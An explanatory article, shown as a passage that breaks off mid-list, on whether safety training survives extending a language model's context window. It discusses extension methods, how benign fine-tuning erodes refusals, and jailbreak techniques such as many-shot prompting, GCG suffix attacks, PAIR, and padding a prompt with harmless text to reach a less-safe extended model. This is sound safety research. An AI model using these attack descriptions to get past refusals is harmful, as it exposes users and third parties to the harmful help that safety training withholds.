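# Can a Language Model's Context Window Be Extended Safely After Safety Training?

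## Context windows, safety training and the order in which models receive them

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its context window is the largest amount of text it can take into account at once. A chat model with a short window loses the beginning of a long conversation, while one with a long window can process a whole novel or the source code of a large program in a single request. Developers usually lengthen the window before safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A developer can also complete safety training on short texts first, then lengthen the window and release the model. Such a model may no longer be safe, because its safety training used inputs far shorter than those it can now receive, and lengthening the window usually involves further training, which can disturb what the model learned before.

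### Tokens, attention and the window

Models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a single character, a whole short word or a piece of a long one, and 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. The context window has to hold the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any uploaded documents and images, and the reply itself, all of which count towards its limit. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the huge body of text used in training.

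Attention connects these tokens. For each token, the model computes a score against every token before it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. It repeats this layer after layer. In "Maria rang her sister because the car had broken down", attention lets the model use information from "Maria" when it processes "her".

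The price of comparing everything with everything is steep. A text of *n* tokens has roughly *n*²/2 pairs, so a text of 8,000 tokens has about 32 million and a text of 128,000 tokens about 8.2 billion: 256 times as many pairs for 16 times the length. If a developer trains on a fixed total of text but cuts it into pieces 16 times as long, the attention part of the bill goes up about sixteenfold. (The rest of the computation grows only in line with the amount of text.)

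Context windows have grown very large all the same. When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) presented its window as the longest of any large foundation model. The first Llama 3 models, which Meta released that April, still had windows of about 8,000 tokens. By late 2026, a million tokens is ordinary among the leading commercial models. Anthropic lists that figure for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 for most of its older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives the same limits for that newer model. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives up to a million. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (Yang, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives Gemini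 4 Argon a window of about a million, shared by input, reasoning and output. Models with downloadable weights tend to have smaller windows. Gemma 4, for example, takes up to 256,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*.

These are upper limits on what a model accepts, and a model may not use a full window well. Anthropic warns its customers that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count rises, an effect it calls context rot.

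A model can also learn from text in its context window. If a prompt lists a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends on a new English word, a large enough model will supply the French without being told to translate. Researchers call this in-context learning: the model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trace the first demonstration to OpenAI's GPT-3. They add that in-context learning improves performance on summarisation, arithmetic and all sorts of arbitrary tasks, and that researchers are still studying how it works. The model doesn't retain the pattern once the prompt is gone. A longer window has room for more examples. At 100 tokens each, 80 examples fit into 8,000 tokens and 10,000 fit into a million.

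### The usual order of training

Developers of a chat model start with pretraining. They collect trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token. The pretrained model writes fluently and reproduces many facts, but it is not yet an assistant and may well answer a question with more questions of the same kind. Context extension normally comes next. Developers usually train the model further on next-token prediction with long documents, which is known as continued pretraining, and change how it encodes the position of each token.

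The developer turns the model into an assistant only after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations until it tends to produce similar replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Developers use both methods to make the model helpful and harmless. Harmlessness training, or safety training, teaches a model to decline harmful requests and behave safely. It has to be selective, because a model that also refuses innocent requests (over-refusal) is a poor assistant.

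*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes the full order of training for one family of models. Meta pretrained the largest, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens, starting with sequences of 4,096 tokens and soon moving to 8,192. Meta says it left long sequences until near the end because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. It then raised the window from 8K to 128K tokens in six steps, using about 800 billion tokens of text.

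At each step, the model had to pass two tests before the window grew again. It had to find planted information in a text of the current length without fail, and its scores on short-text benchmarks had to have "recovered completely". The second test suggests that each extension temporarily worsened the model's performance on short texts. Neither test measured refusals, nor did it need to, because the model had not yet learned to refuse anything.

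Post-training followed in six rounds. Each round began with new example conversations and new human judgements about which of two replies was better. Meta fine-tuned the model on the conversations and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply to a prompt relative to the other reply. Meta used DPO in place of reinforcement learning. It had also tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

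Most of this material was short, with human preference examples averaging 1,042 tokens. But fine-tuning on short conversations alone had significantly damaged the model's ability to handle long ones, so the team needed long examples too. Because it was largely impractical to have people read and annotate very long texts, the team used earlier versions of Llama 3 to generate questions, answers and summaries for long documents. The best mixture contained about 0.1% long examples. These averaged about 38,000 tokens each, against 846 for the mix as a whole, so they made up about 5% of the text.

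The team used only short texts for DPO and saw no harm to long-context performance, which it suspected was because DPO involves fewer training steps. This finding concerns skill at long tasks and leaves open how the model treats a harmful request inside a long document. The safety data did include some examples meant for long windows, which the team added to counter many-shot jailbreaks, prompts that show an assistant misbehaving repeatedly until the model continues the pattern.

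Other developers have followed the same plan. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining on about 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens, followed by a final pretraining stage on hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of 32,768. Post-training on short texts is common but not universal. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, lists MiniMax-01 as a model whose fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also included long texts, with lengths rising from 8K to a million tokens.

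### Why a developer would lengthen the window last

Saving compute is part of the reason to extend a model's context window after safety training. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, but that alone only justifies extending the window late in pretraining, as Meta did. Waiting until after safety training also makes post-training easier, because a model with a short window needs little compute to generate each reply for scoring, and human annotators can read everything they are judging.

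People who want a longer window often did not make the model themselves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can continue training them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists an 8-billion-weight chat version from April 2024 that had no long-context training. The company Gradient extended this model's window to about a million tokens. According to *From 128K to 4M* (2025), Gradient used 1.4 billion tokens over four stages of continued pretraining, then fine-tuned the model again to strengthen its chat abilities. Meta used more than 500 times as many tokens for its own extension, which reached a much shorter window. *From 128K to 4M* also reports its own extension of the later Llama 3.1 chat model, from a 128K window to as many as four million tokens.

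Gradient could have followed the usual order by starting from the pretrained model, which Meta also publishes, as Google does for Gemma 4. But Gradient would then have had to turn that model into an assistant itself, which took Meta six rounds of annotation and training. A developer who wants a long-window chatbot on a modest budget will therefore start from the finished chatbot.

A longer window can also reach customers as an upgrade to a product they already use. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes a million-token window offered in 2025 as an optional beta feature, open only to some organisations, with higher prices for requests above 200,000 tokens. The company later dropped the beta label for two of its models, according to its announcement *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. An upgrade like this need not involve new training, because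 the limit is partly a product setting. For example, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window for Opus 4.6 of 500,000 tokens in the chat product, a million in the programming tool Claude Code and 200,000 in Claude Cowork. Raising the setting doesn't change the weights, but it lets users send inputs that the old limit blocked, so some of the safety question still applies.

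### Three conditions for a safe extension

Suppose a model's context window was 8,000 tokens when its safety training ended and is now a million tokens. "Still safe" can mean three different things for this model, and a model may meet any two without meeting the third. In all the examples, a user asks how to read a partner's private messages without the partner finding out.

**Retention** means that the model still behaves safely on short inputs after the extension. To check it, a tester gives the same short prompt to the model from before the extension and the model from after it. Retention has failed if, for example, the old model declines a harmful one-line request and the new one explains how to carry it out. The new model might still decline the same request at the end of a long document or a long prompt built as an attack. A developer could produce this pattern by training the extended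 model on new safety examples that were all long.

**Transfer** means that safe behaviour carries over to the new lengths when nobody is attacking. Testing it involves comparing how the same model responds to a bare request and to that request surrounded by a lot of harmless text. For example, the user uploads ten years of household paperwork, asks for a summary of the insurance policies, and then asks about the messages. If the model declines the bare request but answers this one, transfer has failed. Retention is intact, and the model may even resist deliberate long attacks if its developer trained it against the known ones but overlooked ordinary long documents.

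**Resistance** means that safe behaviour withstands inputs that only the new length makes possible. This time the user writes a prompt with thousands of invented exchanges in which an assistant helps people spy on their relatives, and puts the question at the end. In-context learning now favours an answer that helps as well. A model that declines the bare question, and declines it after the paperwork, may give way here. The old window had room for perhaps 80 such exchanges.

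Testers commonly check these conditions with the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. The test set needs innocent requests as well as harmful ones, because on harmful requests alone, a model that declined everything would meet all three conditions and still be useless. The conditions also take the original safety training as their baseline. If the model already explained how to read a partner's messages before its window was extended, the extension did not cause that behavior.

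Retention is the condition that depends most directly on the order of training. It is barely an issue in the usual order, because no extension comes after the safety training. Transfer and resistance matter in either order, since a model such as Llama 3 gets most of its post-training on short texts even though its window is already long. Both are harder to achieve when the order is reversed. Meta could put long examples into its safety data because they already fit in the model's window, whereas a model with an 8,000-token window cannot train on a 100,000-token attack until the window is extended.

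## How the window of a safety-trained model is extended

A developer can't lengthen a model's window just by deleting the limit on input length. The first Llama models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and on texts of 4,096 tokens they predict about as badly as an untrained model. They fail because of how they encode the position of each token. Every method described here changes that encoding, and most developers then train the model further so that it adapts to the change. These two steps carry different risks for a safety-trained model, because a new encoding leaves the weights unchanged while further training alters the weights that produce refusals.

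### How rotary encoding represents distance

To compute an attention score, the model derives a list of numbers called a query from the later token and another called a key from the earlier one, then measures how well the two match. On its own, this score does not depend on the distance between the tokens, so a given query and key would produce the same score whether the tokens were 5 or 5,000 positions apart.

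Rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, adds the missing information. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position *m* and a key at position *n*, the arrows of pair *j* turn by *m*θ_j and *n*θ_j. How well they match then depends on the difference between those angles, and so on the distance *m* − *n*. The whole score is a sum of waves:

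score = Σ_j [ A_j cos((*m* − *n*)θ_j) + B_j sin((*m* − *n*)θ_j) ]

A_j and B_j depend on the content of the two tokens. Each pair turns at a speed of θ_j = b^(−2j/d), where d is the length of the query and b, the base, is 10,000 in the first Llama models. In the 7-billion-weight version, d is 128, so there are 64 pairs. The fastest turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and completes a turn about every six tokens. The slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for one turn. Like the hands of a clock, the fast pairs distinguish nearby positions and the slow ones separate near from far.

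Within 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair rotates less than 14 degrees, and 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a full circle. At a distance of 4,000 tokens, most of those 23 are at angles that never occurred in training, which can badly distort the scores. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) fitted the score formula to random values at distances up to 2,048. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within that range but could exceed 8,000 beyond it. This can happen because a sum of this many waves can take almost any shape, and training constrains only the part of the curve that it covers.

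Real models fail in the same way. When Chen and colleagues gave a Llama model more than 2,048 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, jumped from about 7 to over 1,000. A model in this state can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the answer is only 100 tokens earlier. Training on longer texts without changing the encoding barely helps. After more than 10,000 batches, the usable window had grown from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

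### Rescaling the positions

Linear interpolation is the simplest remedy. It divides every position by *s*, the ratio of the new window length to the old, before computing the angles. Stretching a window of 8,192 tokens to about a million requires *s* = 128. The model then treats position 1,000,000 as about position 7,812, within the range it trained on. Neighbouring tokens are now 1/128 of a step apart, which is possible because an arrow can turn by any angle, including the angle for a fractional position.

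Chen and colleagues proved that scores at these in-between positions stay close to the scores at the whole positions on either side. Their upper bound on the error is at least 600 times smaller than the corresponding bound for unseen distances. They extended the window of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with only 1,000 training steps. The extended model's perplexity on book text was 7.23 with 2,048 tokens of context and 6.77 with 32,768. The original model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens was slightly better, at 7.20. The team had expected this small loss because the method squeezes the old positions into a narrower range.

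The squeeze slows every pair equally, including the fast ones that distinguish neighbouring tokens. At *s* = 128, the fastest pair turns by less than half a degree from one token to the next, down from 57 degrees. NTK-aware scaling, which a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed in June 2023, avoids this by raising the base b. The fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest slows by a factor of 128, and a pair in the middle slows by a factor of about 11. YaRN, a later method, sorts the pairs by how many turns they complete within the original window. It leaves the fast pairs unchanged, divides the speed of the slow ones by *s*, and blends the two treatments for those in between. It also adjusts how sharply the model concentrates its attention, since long inputs tend to spread it out.

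The choice of extension method matters for short prompts too. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, compared Llama 2's average attention pattern at 2,048 tokens, well within its original window, with its pattern under each method. On a scale where 0 means identical, linear interpolation differed from the original by 1.29, NTK-aware scaling by 0.06 and YaRN by 0.05. A model extended with YaRN therefore distributes its attention over a short harmful request almost as it did before. That makes a change in its refusals less likely but doesn't rule one out, because an average over many texts can hide a shift in the few places that affect refusals.

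All three methods need further training to work at long distances. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that this is unavoidable. Any rescaling has to compress the slow pairs to keep their angles within the trained range. But the parts of the model that search the text by content rely mostly on the slow pairs, so compression shifts their attention at long range. In a test at twice the training length, a model with YaRN and no further training found the item belonging to a given key in 0.5% of trials. It kept predicting fluent text, much as if the beginning of the input were missing.

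Training on long texts reduces the problem. Zhong and colleagues trained two models on the same number of tokens, one in pieces of 4,000 tokens and the other in pieces of 32,000. The second was much better at finding planted sentences in long documents. Developers who want a usable long window therefore normally follow the rescaling with continued pretraining.

### Reusing positions or removing them

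Dual chunk attention needs no training. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, cut a long text into chunks shorter than the original window and reuse position numbers from chunk to chunk. In their small example, a model has trained on positions 0 to 9 and has to process 12 tokens. The method forms two chunks of six and numbers the keys 0 to 5 in each. The number of a query then depends on where the key is:

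- For a key in the same chunk, the query also has a number from 0 to 5, so the distance between them is exact.
- For a key in the chunk just before, the first four queries have the numbers 6, 7, 8 and 9 and the rest all have 9, which keeps the distances between close neighbours exact.
- For a key further back, which only a longer text would have, every query has the number 9.

No distance exceeds 9, so no arrow reaches an untrained angle, but the model receives only a rough measure of how far away distant text is. This method extended the window of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 from 4,096 tokens to more than 100,000. An and colleagues also applied it to the chat versions of Llama 2, which had been safety-trained.

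In the small example, the first ten tokens, which fill the original window, all keep their true distances. With the Llama 2 settings (chunks of 3,072 tokens and a window of 4,096), the first 4,096 tokens do too. The model therefore runs the same computation as before on any prompt that fits in the original window, so it will still decline any of those prompts that it used to decline.

DroPE, a method from Gelberg and colleagues, deletes the rotary encoding instead. A model can still determine token order without it because each token attends only to those before it. Models trained without any encoding from the start do worse because they are slow to develop attention patterns that depend on position. DroPE therefore keeps the encoding for most of pretraining, removes it near the end, and continues training at the original length until the model has adapted. On three long-context tasks, a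 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 26.1 with DroPE, 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 with YaRN, although the DroPE model had not trained on long texts.

DroPE avoids training on long sequences, but it still changes the weights. Llama 2 needed 20 billion tokens of further training, which the team counts as about 0.5% of its pretraining. If a developer applied DroPE to a finished chat model, all of this training would come after safety training. Deleting the positional embeddings also affects attention in every prompt, including a one-line harmful request.

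### UltraLong-8B, a safety-trained model with a window of four million tokens

*From 128K to 4M* describes the most fully documented case of a developer lengthening the window after safety training. A team from NVIDIA and the University of Illinois started from the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and produced three UltraLong-8B models, with windows of one, two and four million tokens.

For continued pretraining, the team collected a billion tokens of text in which long documents were over-represented, and joined the documents into sequences as long as the target window. It used YaRN with scaling factors of 128, 256 and 512, which are relative to the 8,192-token sequences of Llama 3's main pretraining, since 128 times 8,192 is 1,048,576. Meta had already applied a factor of 8 to extend the window to 128K. For the slowest pairs, the thousandth token of a prompt was therefore encoded as position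 125 before the team's extension and as about position 8 after it, with the factor of 128. The team set YaRN's thresholds at one and four turns within the original window, which works out to 29 of the model's 64 pairs fully compressed, 29 unchanged and 6 in between.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 3 × 10⁻⁵. Training took about five hours for the smallest window and 13 for the largest on 256 NVIDIA H100 chips. A billion tokens is only about a thousand sequences for the one-million-token model and 250 for the four-million-token one. *From 128K to 4M* also reports that going straight to the target length worked better than extending in stages, as Gradient did.

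The team then fine-tuned each model to improve its ability to follow instructions and reason, using 100,000 example conversations about general topics, mathematics and programming, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Every example was shorter than 8,000 tokens, and this stage took about half an hour. None of the datasets was specifically about safety, although ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, may have included some refusals.

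All three UltraLong models found a planted number at every length and depth up to their full windows. They also kept their general abilities, averaging 62.47, 61.06 and 60.95 on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, compared with 61.45 for the original Llama 3.1. Two other extended Llama models scored far lower. Gradient's million-token model averaged 37.36, and ProLong, which has a 512K window and trained on 41 billion tokens, averaged 40.81. Both started from the older Llama 3, whose score is missing from the comparison, so the size of their decline is uncertain. ProLong matched the original Llama 3.1 on general knowledge but solved only 10% of the programming problems.

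None of the five tests involves a harmful request. *From 128K to 4M* says it "does not address safety alignment" and leaves the risk of harmful output to future research. There appear to be no published refusal measurements for the UltraLong, Gradient or ProLong models. *LongSafety* (2024), which introduced a safety test for long inputs, lists results for models from the Llama, Qwen, InternLM and DeepSeek families and for several commercial models, but names none of these three.

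A good general score can't replace the missing safety measurements. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safety training of chat models in 2023, the models kept their ordinary abilities and did slightly better on some tasks.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made it widely known that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Its best-known experiments used harmful examples, but one set used ordinary data that a well-meaning customer might choose. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass on Alpaca, a collection of about 50,000 everyday instructions with helpful answers, using Meta's recommended settings. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies given the worst grade rose from 0.3%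 to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it from 0.6% to 12.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The model may forget its safety training when later training doesn't rehearse it, or the new examples may push it towards helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness. Later researchers often describe the first explanation in terms of a "safe basin", a region around the trained weights in which the model keeps refusing. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses this approach to track how the weights drift towards dangerous directions during fine-tuning.

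If drift is the cause, gentler training should do less harm. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches made the loss of safety worse. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the damage to poor training settings. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and related settings cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered after training on Dolly from 16% to about 5%, with no loss of usefulness. Keeping a running average of the weights during training, which holds the final model closer to its starting point, reduced the share to about 3%. The paper's main measure is crude because it counts any reply containing a standard refusal phrase as safe.

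Kim and colleagues also found that the choice of data matters a great deal. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model answered 18% of harmful requests, compared with 0.2% after fine-tuning on the same amount of data from ORCA, another set of harmless instructions. ORCA resembled safety data slightly more than Alpaca did, but the similarity was so low that they doubted it fully explained the difference.

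Other researchers think good training settings are not enough. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account in which fine-tuning inherently trades some safety for capability. The size of the trade-off depends on how similar the data are and on the shape of the region around the trained weights. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a Mistral model, which had the weakest safety training of those tested, became substantially less safe even at a cautious learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. It suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk by choosing models with stronger safety training. Lower learning rates also tended to leave the models less accurate at the task they were learning.

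These disagreements are mostly about how large the loss is and how much of it a developer can avoid. The finding that harmless training can weaken refusals has held up, including for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that UltraLong started from. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that this model became substantially less safe after standard fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, though less so than after training on harmful data.

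All of this evidence concerns fine-tuning. In continued pretraining, the model trains on long documents, most of which contain no requests, so it practices neither answering harmful questions nor declining them. The closest evidence is in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which trained finished chat models further on a substantial number of tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models generally stayed as aligned as they had been at the end of post-training. This is an encouraging sign that alignment can survive further training, but the material was conversations and exercises rather than the long documents used for extension, and the experiment did not change the position encoding.

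### What this means for retention

Without refusal measurements to go on, the last column of this table is inference.

| Method | Weights | Processing of a prompt that fitted the old window | Likely effect on short-prompt refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual chunk attention | Unchanged | Same as before | None |
| NTK-aware scaling or YaRN, no training | Unchanged | Slow pairs compressed | Small |
| Linear interpolation, no training | Unchanged | All pairs compressed | Uncertain, probably larger |
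| Rescaling plus further training (UltraLong, Gradient, ProLong) | Changed | New positions and new weights | Some loss, of unknown size |
| DroPE on a chat model | Changed | No position encoding, and new weights | Some loss, of unknown size |

Research on where refusals are located in a model gives some evidence that methods that change only positions are low-risk. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusals mainly in the middle of the network and in its MLP layers, which process each token separately after attention has mixed in information from the others. Rescaling doesn't alter those layers, but it does alter what attention passes to them, so a badly distorted encoding could still disrupt refusals. A developer can avoid that risk for inputs that fit in the old window by applying the new scaling only to longer ones.

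For UltraLong, the evidence points both ways. Its continued pretraining used a learning rate above the 2 × 10⁻⁵ at which Llama 2 lost safety on Alpaca and Mistral lost it in the *DataRx* experiments. On the other hand, it involved few updates. Even if every sequence had its own update, the four-million-token model had at most about 250, against roughly 400 in the Alpaca experiment. (Learning rates and update counts are only loosely comparable between such different kinds of training.)

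The fine-tuning stage may be the greater danger, even though it was short and used a much lower learning rate. It trained the model to follow instructions again, with almost no examples of when to decline them. The data included AlpacaGPT4, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with answers from GPT-4, and three collections of maths problems, the kind of material that weakened the same starting model in *RefusalGuard*. It also included SlimOrca, which is related to the ORCA data that did almost no harm. The model will most likely still decline many harmful requests, but fewer than before.

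The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, passed only 62.75% of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026). An extended model that passed 60% would have kept nearly all of that safety but would still be a poor choice for a public service. Anyone testing Gradient's model or ProLong would also have to allow for their weaker general abilities, because a model that gives a muddled answer to a harmful request may look safe when it is only incompetent. This is one reason to follow the advice in the title of *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026).

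Developers have several ways to limit the loss of safety, though the experiments behind them used ordinary fine-tuning on short tasks. The most obvious is to mix safety examples into the new data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst grade fell from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Using more than 250 examples made little difference.

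Methods that tie the model more directly to its earlier behaviour seem to work better. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applied techniques from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without losing old ones. The most successful, DER, stores some earlier examples with the model's original outputs and keeps training the model to reproduce those outputs. It preserved safety in Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, even when some of the new data were harmful. A developer extending a chat model could store its refusals before the extension and replay them during continued pretraining. Replaying short examples like these would not necessarily protect the model at the new lengths as well.

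The original developer can also make safety harder to lose by teaching it during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models that learned safe behaviour from pretraining onwards with models that learned it only in fine-tuning. All of them rarely answered harmful requests at first. After further fine-tuning on maths problems, the models with safety in their pretraining became only marginally less safe, while the others deteriorated much more. This doesn't help a company like Gradient, which starts from a published model and can't change how it was pretrained.

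Such a company could instead keep the original model for every conversation that fits into the old window and use the extended model only for longer ones. Short prompts would then get exactly the old behaviour. But the company would have to run two models, and a conversation that outgrew the old window would switch models partway through. A user could also paste in enough harmless text to reach the extended model, which might then answer requests that the original would refuse.

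## Whether safety training on short texts carries over to long ones

A model that still refuses harmful requests in short prompts after its context window is extended may not refuse them in long ones. From short safety training examples, a model could learn to decline requests for help with spying on a partner, or to decline them only when they make up most of the prompt. Both rules produce the same replies on every short example, so the examples alone don't determine which one the model learns.

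### Skills learned on short examples

Several developers have fine-tuned models for ordinary skills on short conversations and found that the models then did better with long documents too. This suggests that safety training on short texts might also carry over.

*Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built chat models with windows of a million tokens. The last training stage used a preference method similar to DPO, and no sample in it exceeded 8,192 tokens. After this stage, scores rose on LongBench-Chat, which grades answers to questions about long documents on a ten-point scale. The 7-billion-weight model went from 7.32 to 8.08, the 14-billion one from 8.56 to 8.76, and the commercial Qwen2.5-Turbo from 7.60 to 8.34. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives two reasons for using only short texts at this stage, which apply equally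 to safety training: reinforcement learning on long texts is expensive, and few scoring systems can judge answers to long tasks.

However, the fine-tuning before the preference stage had already trained these models to follow instructions in long texts, using examples of up to 262,144 tokens.

ProLong, a Llama 3 model with an extended context window, provides clearer evidence. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it only on UltraChat, whose conversations average 1,200 tokens and never exceed 4,100. They also tried mixing in synthetic long examples, such as questions about long documents and summaries of books. The average score on six long-context tasks fell from 55.7 with no long examples to 54.1 with 1% and 43.3 with 50%.

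Meta found the opposite with Llama 3, where fine-tuning on short conversations alone damaged long-context skill. Gao and colleagues suggest that the amount of data may explain the difference. Meta used much more instruction data than they did, and a model trained on that many short conversations may need some long examples to keep its long-context skill.

For ProLong, Gao and colleagues also compared extending the pretrained Llama 3 with extending the chat version, which had already been through post-training. The chat version led to slightly better results on long tasks and much better results on short ones. Some of what Meta taught the model in post-training therefore seems to have survived the extension, though its refusals have not been measured.

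Other teams have trained on long texts too, rather than relying on transfer alone. *Priming* (2026), which converts existing models into a more efficient hybrid design, describes a recipe that fine-tunes on reasoning data at 32K tokens, extends the window to 128K, and then trains on another 3 billion tokens of instruction data at the full length. *MiniMax-01* (2025) also describes training on long texts after short ones. Half the prompts in its second fine-tuning stage are long, and a later stage applies DPO at the full length.

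Refusals also differ from these skills in ways that weaken the analogy. An average score of eight out of ten is good on a test of long-document skill, but a model that refuses only eight out of ten harmful requests is not safe. Skills tests nearly always reward a model for using the document, whereas a safe model must sometimes ignore instructions in the document. Attackers also choose text to make the model fail, while nobody chooses the documents in a skills test for that purpose.

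### Short training against longer attacks

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied whether training a model against short suffix attacks also protects it against longer ones. In a suffix attack, the attacker appends a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request. A search program chooses the tokens that make the model most likely to begin its reply with something like "Sure, here is". The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer runs the attack during training and teaches the model to decline the resulting prompts. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to find, so training would be faster if short suffixes were enough.

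The theoretical part of the work uses a much simplified transformer, with a single layer and a linear form of attention. Its task is to learn a rule from examples in the prompt. Each prompt lists *N* pairs of an input *x* (a list of *d* numbers) and an output *y*, all of which follow the same hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict *y* for a new *x*. The attacker appends *M* further pairs and may shift each of their inputs by a limited distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. Fu and colleagues proved that a model trained against *M*_train altered pairs and attacked with *M*_test has an expected error of at most

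O(*d*) + O(*d*²/*N*) + O(*N*² · *M*_test² / *M*_train⁴)

Only the last term depends on the length of the attack. If the attack becomes 100 times longer, *M*_test² grows by a factor of 10,000. Making the training suffix 10 times longer increases *M*_train⁴ by the same factor, which leaves the bound unchanged. In this sense, training on suffixes of length about √*M* is enough to defend against attacks of length *M*.

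To test the idea on real models, the team trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights against GCG, a suffix attack. The training suffixes had 5 to 50 tokens and the test suffixes 5 to 120, which gave 48 combinations per model. With GCG as the test attack, the attack success rate rose with the ratio √*M*_test/*M*_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

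The relationship was less reliable for attacks that the models had not trained against. For two other search methods, BEAST and GCQ, it held in some models but not in Llama-3-8B, where the correlations were 0.26 and 0. Two further methods almost never succeeded after training, so they showed no trend. Adversarial training also helped Vicuna-7B resist PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language, but training on longer suffixes did not help more. PAIR succeeded 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones.

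If the square-root rule held for much longer attacks, a developer who completes safety training first could defend against them with short training texts. Keeping the ratio of training length to the square root of attack length at its value for 20-token training and 120-token attacks, a million-token suffix would require training suffixes of only about 1,800 tokens, which fit easily into an 8,000-token window. But a million tokens is more than 8,000 times the length of the longest attack in the experiments. The proof also assumes that the suffix is at most a constant factor longer than the original prompt, an assumption that fails for a one-line request followed by a million tokens of attack.

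A more basic limitation is that the square-root result covers suffix attacks, and most long inputs are not suffix attacks. A long document contains no string optimised by a search program. The danger is that the model treats a harmful request differently because so much harmless text surrounds it. A many-shot jailbreak does contain examples, as the prompts in the proof do, but its dialogues consistently demonstrate a different rule, that the assistant helps with anything, whereas the altered pairs in the proof are distorted examples of the correct rule. The result therefore does not cover many-shot jailbreaks either, and training on many-shot prompts raises problems of its own.

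### A safety training set of long texts

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from *LongSafety*, in which Mianqiu Huang, Xiaoran Liu and colleagues compared long and short safety data. (Lu and colleagues gave the name *LongSafety* to a separate benchmark, which measures how safely models respond in long contexts.)

Huang's team built a training set of 17,000 examples that average 40,900 tokens. Each example consists of a long context, a question and a safe reply. The examples cover eight tasks:

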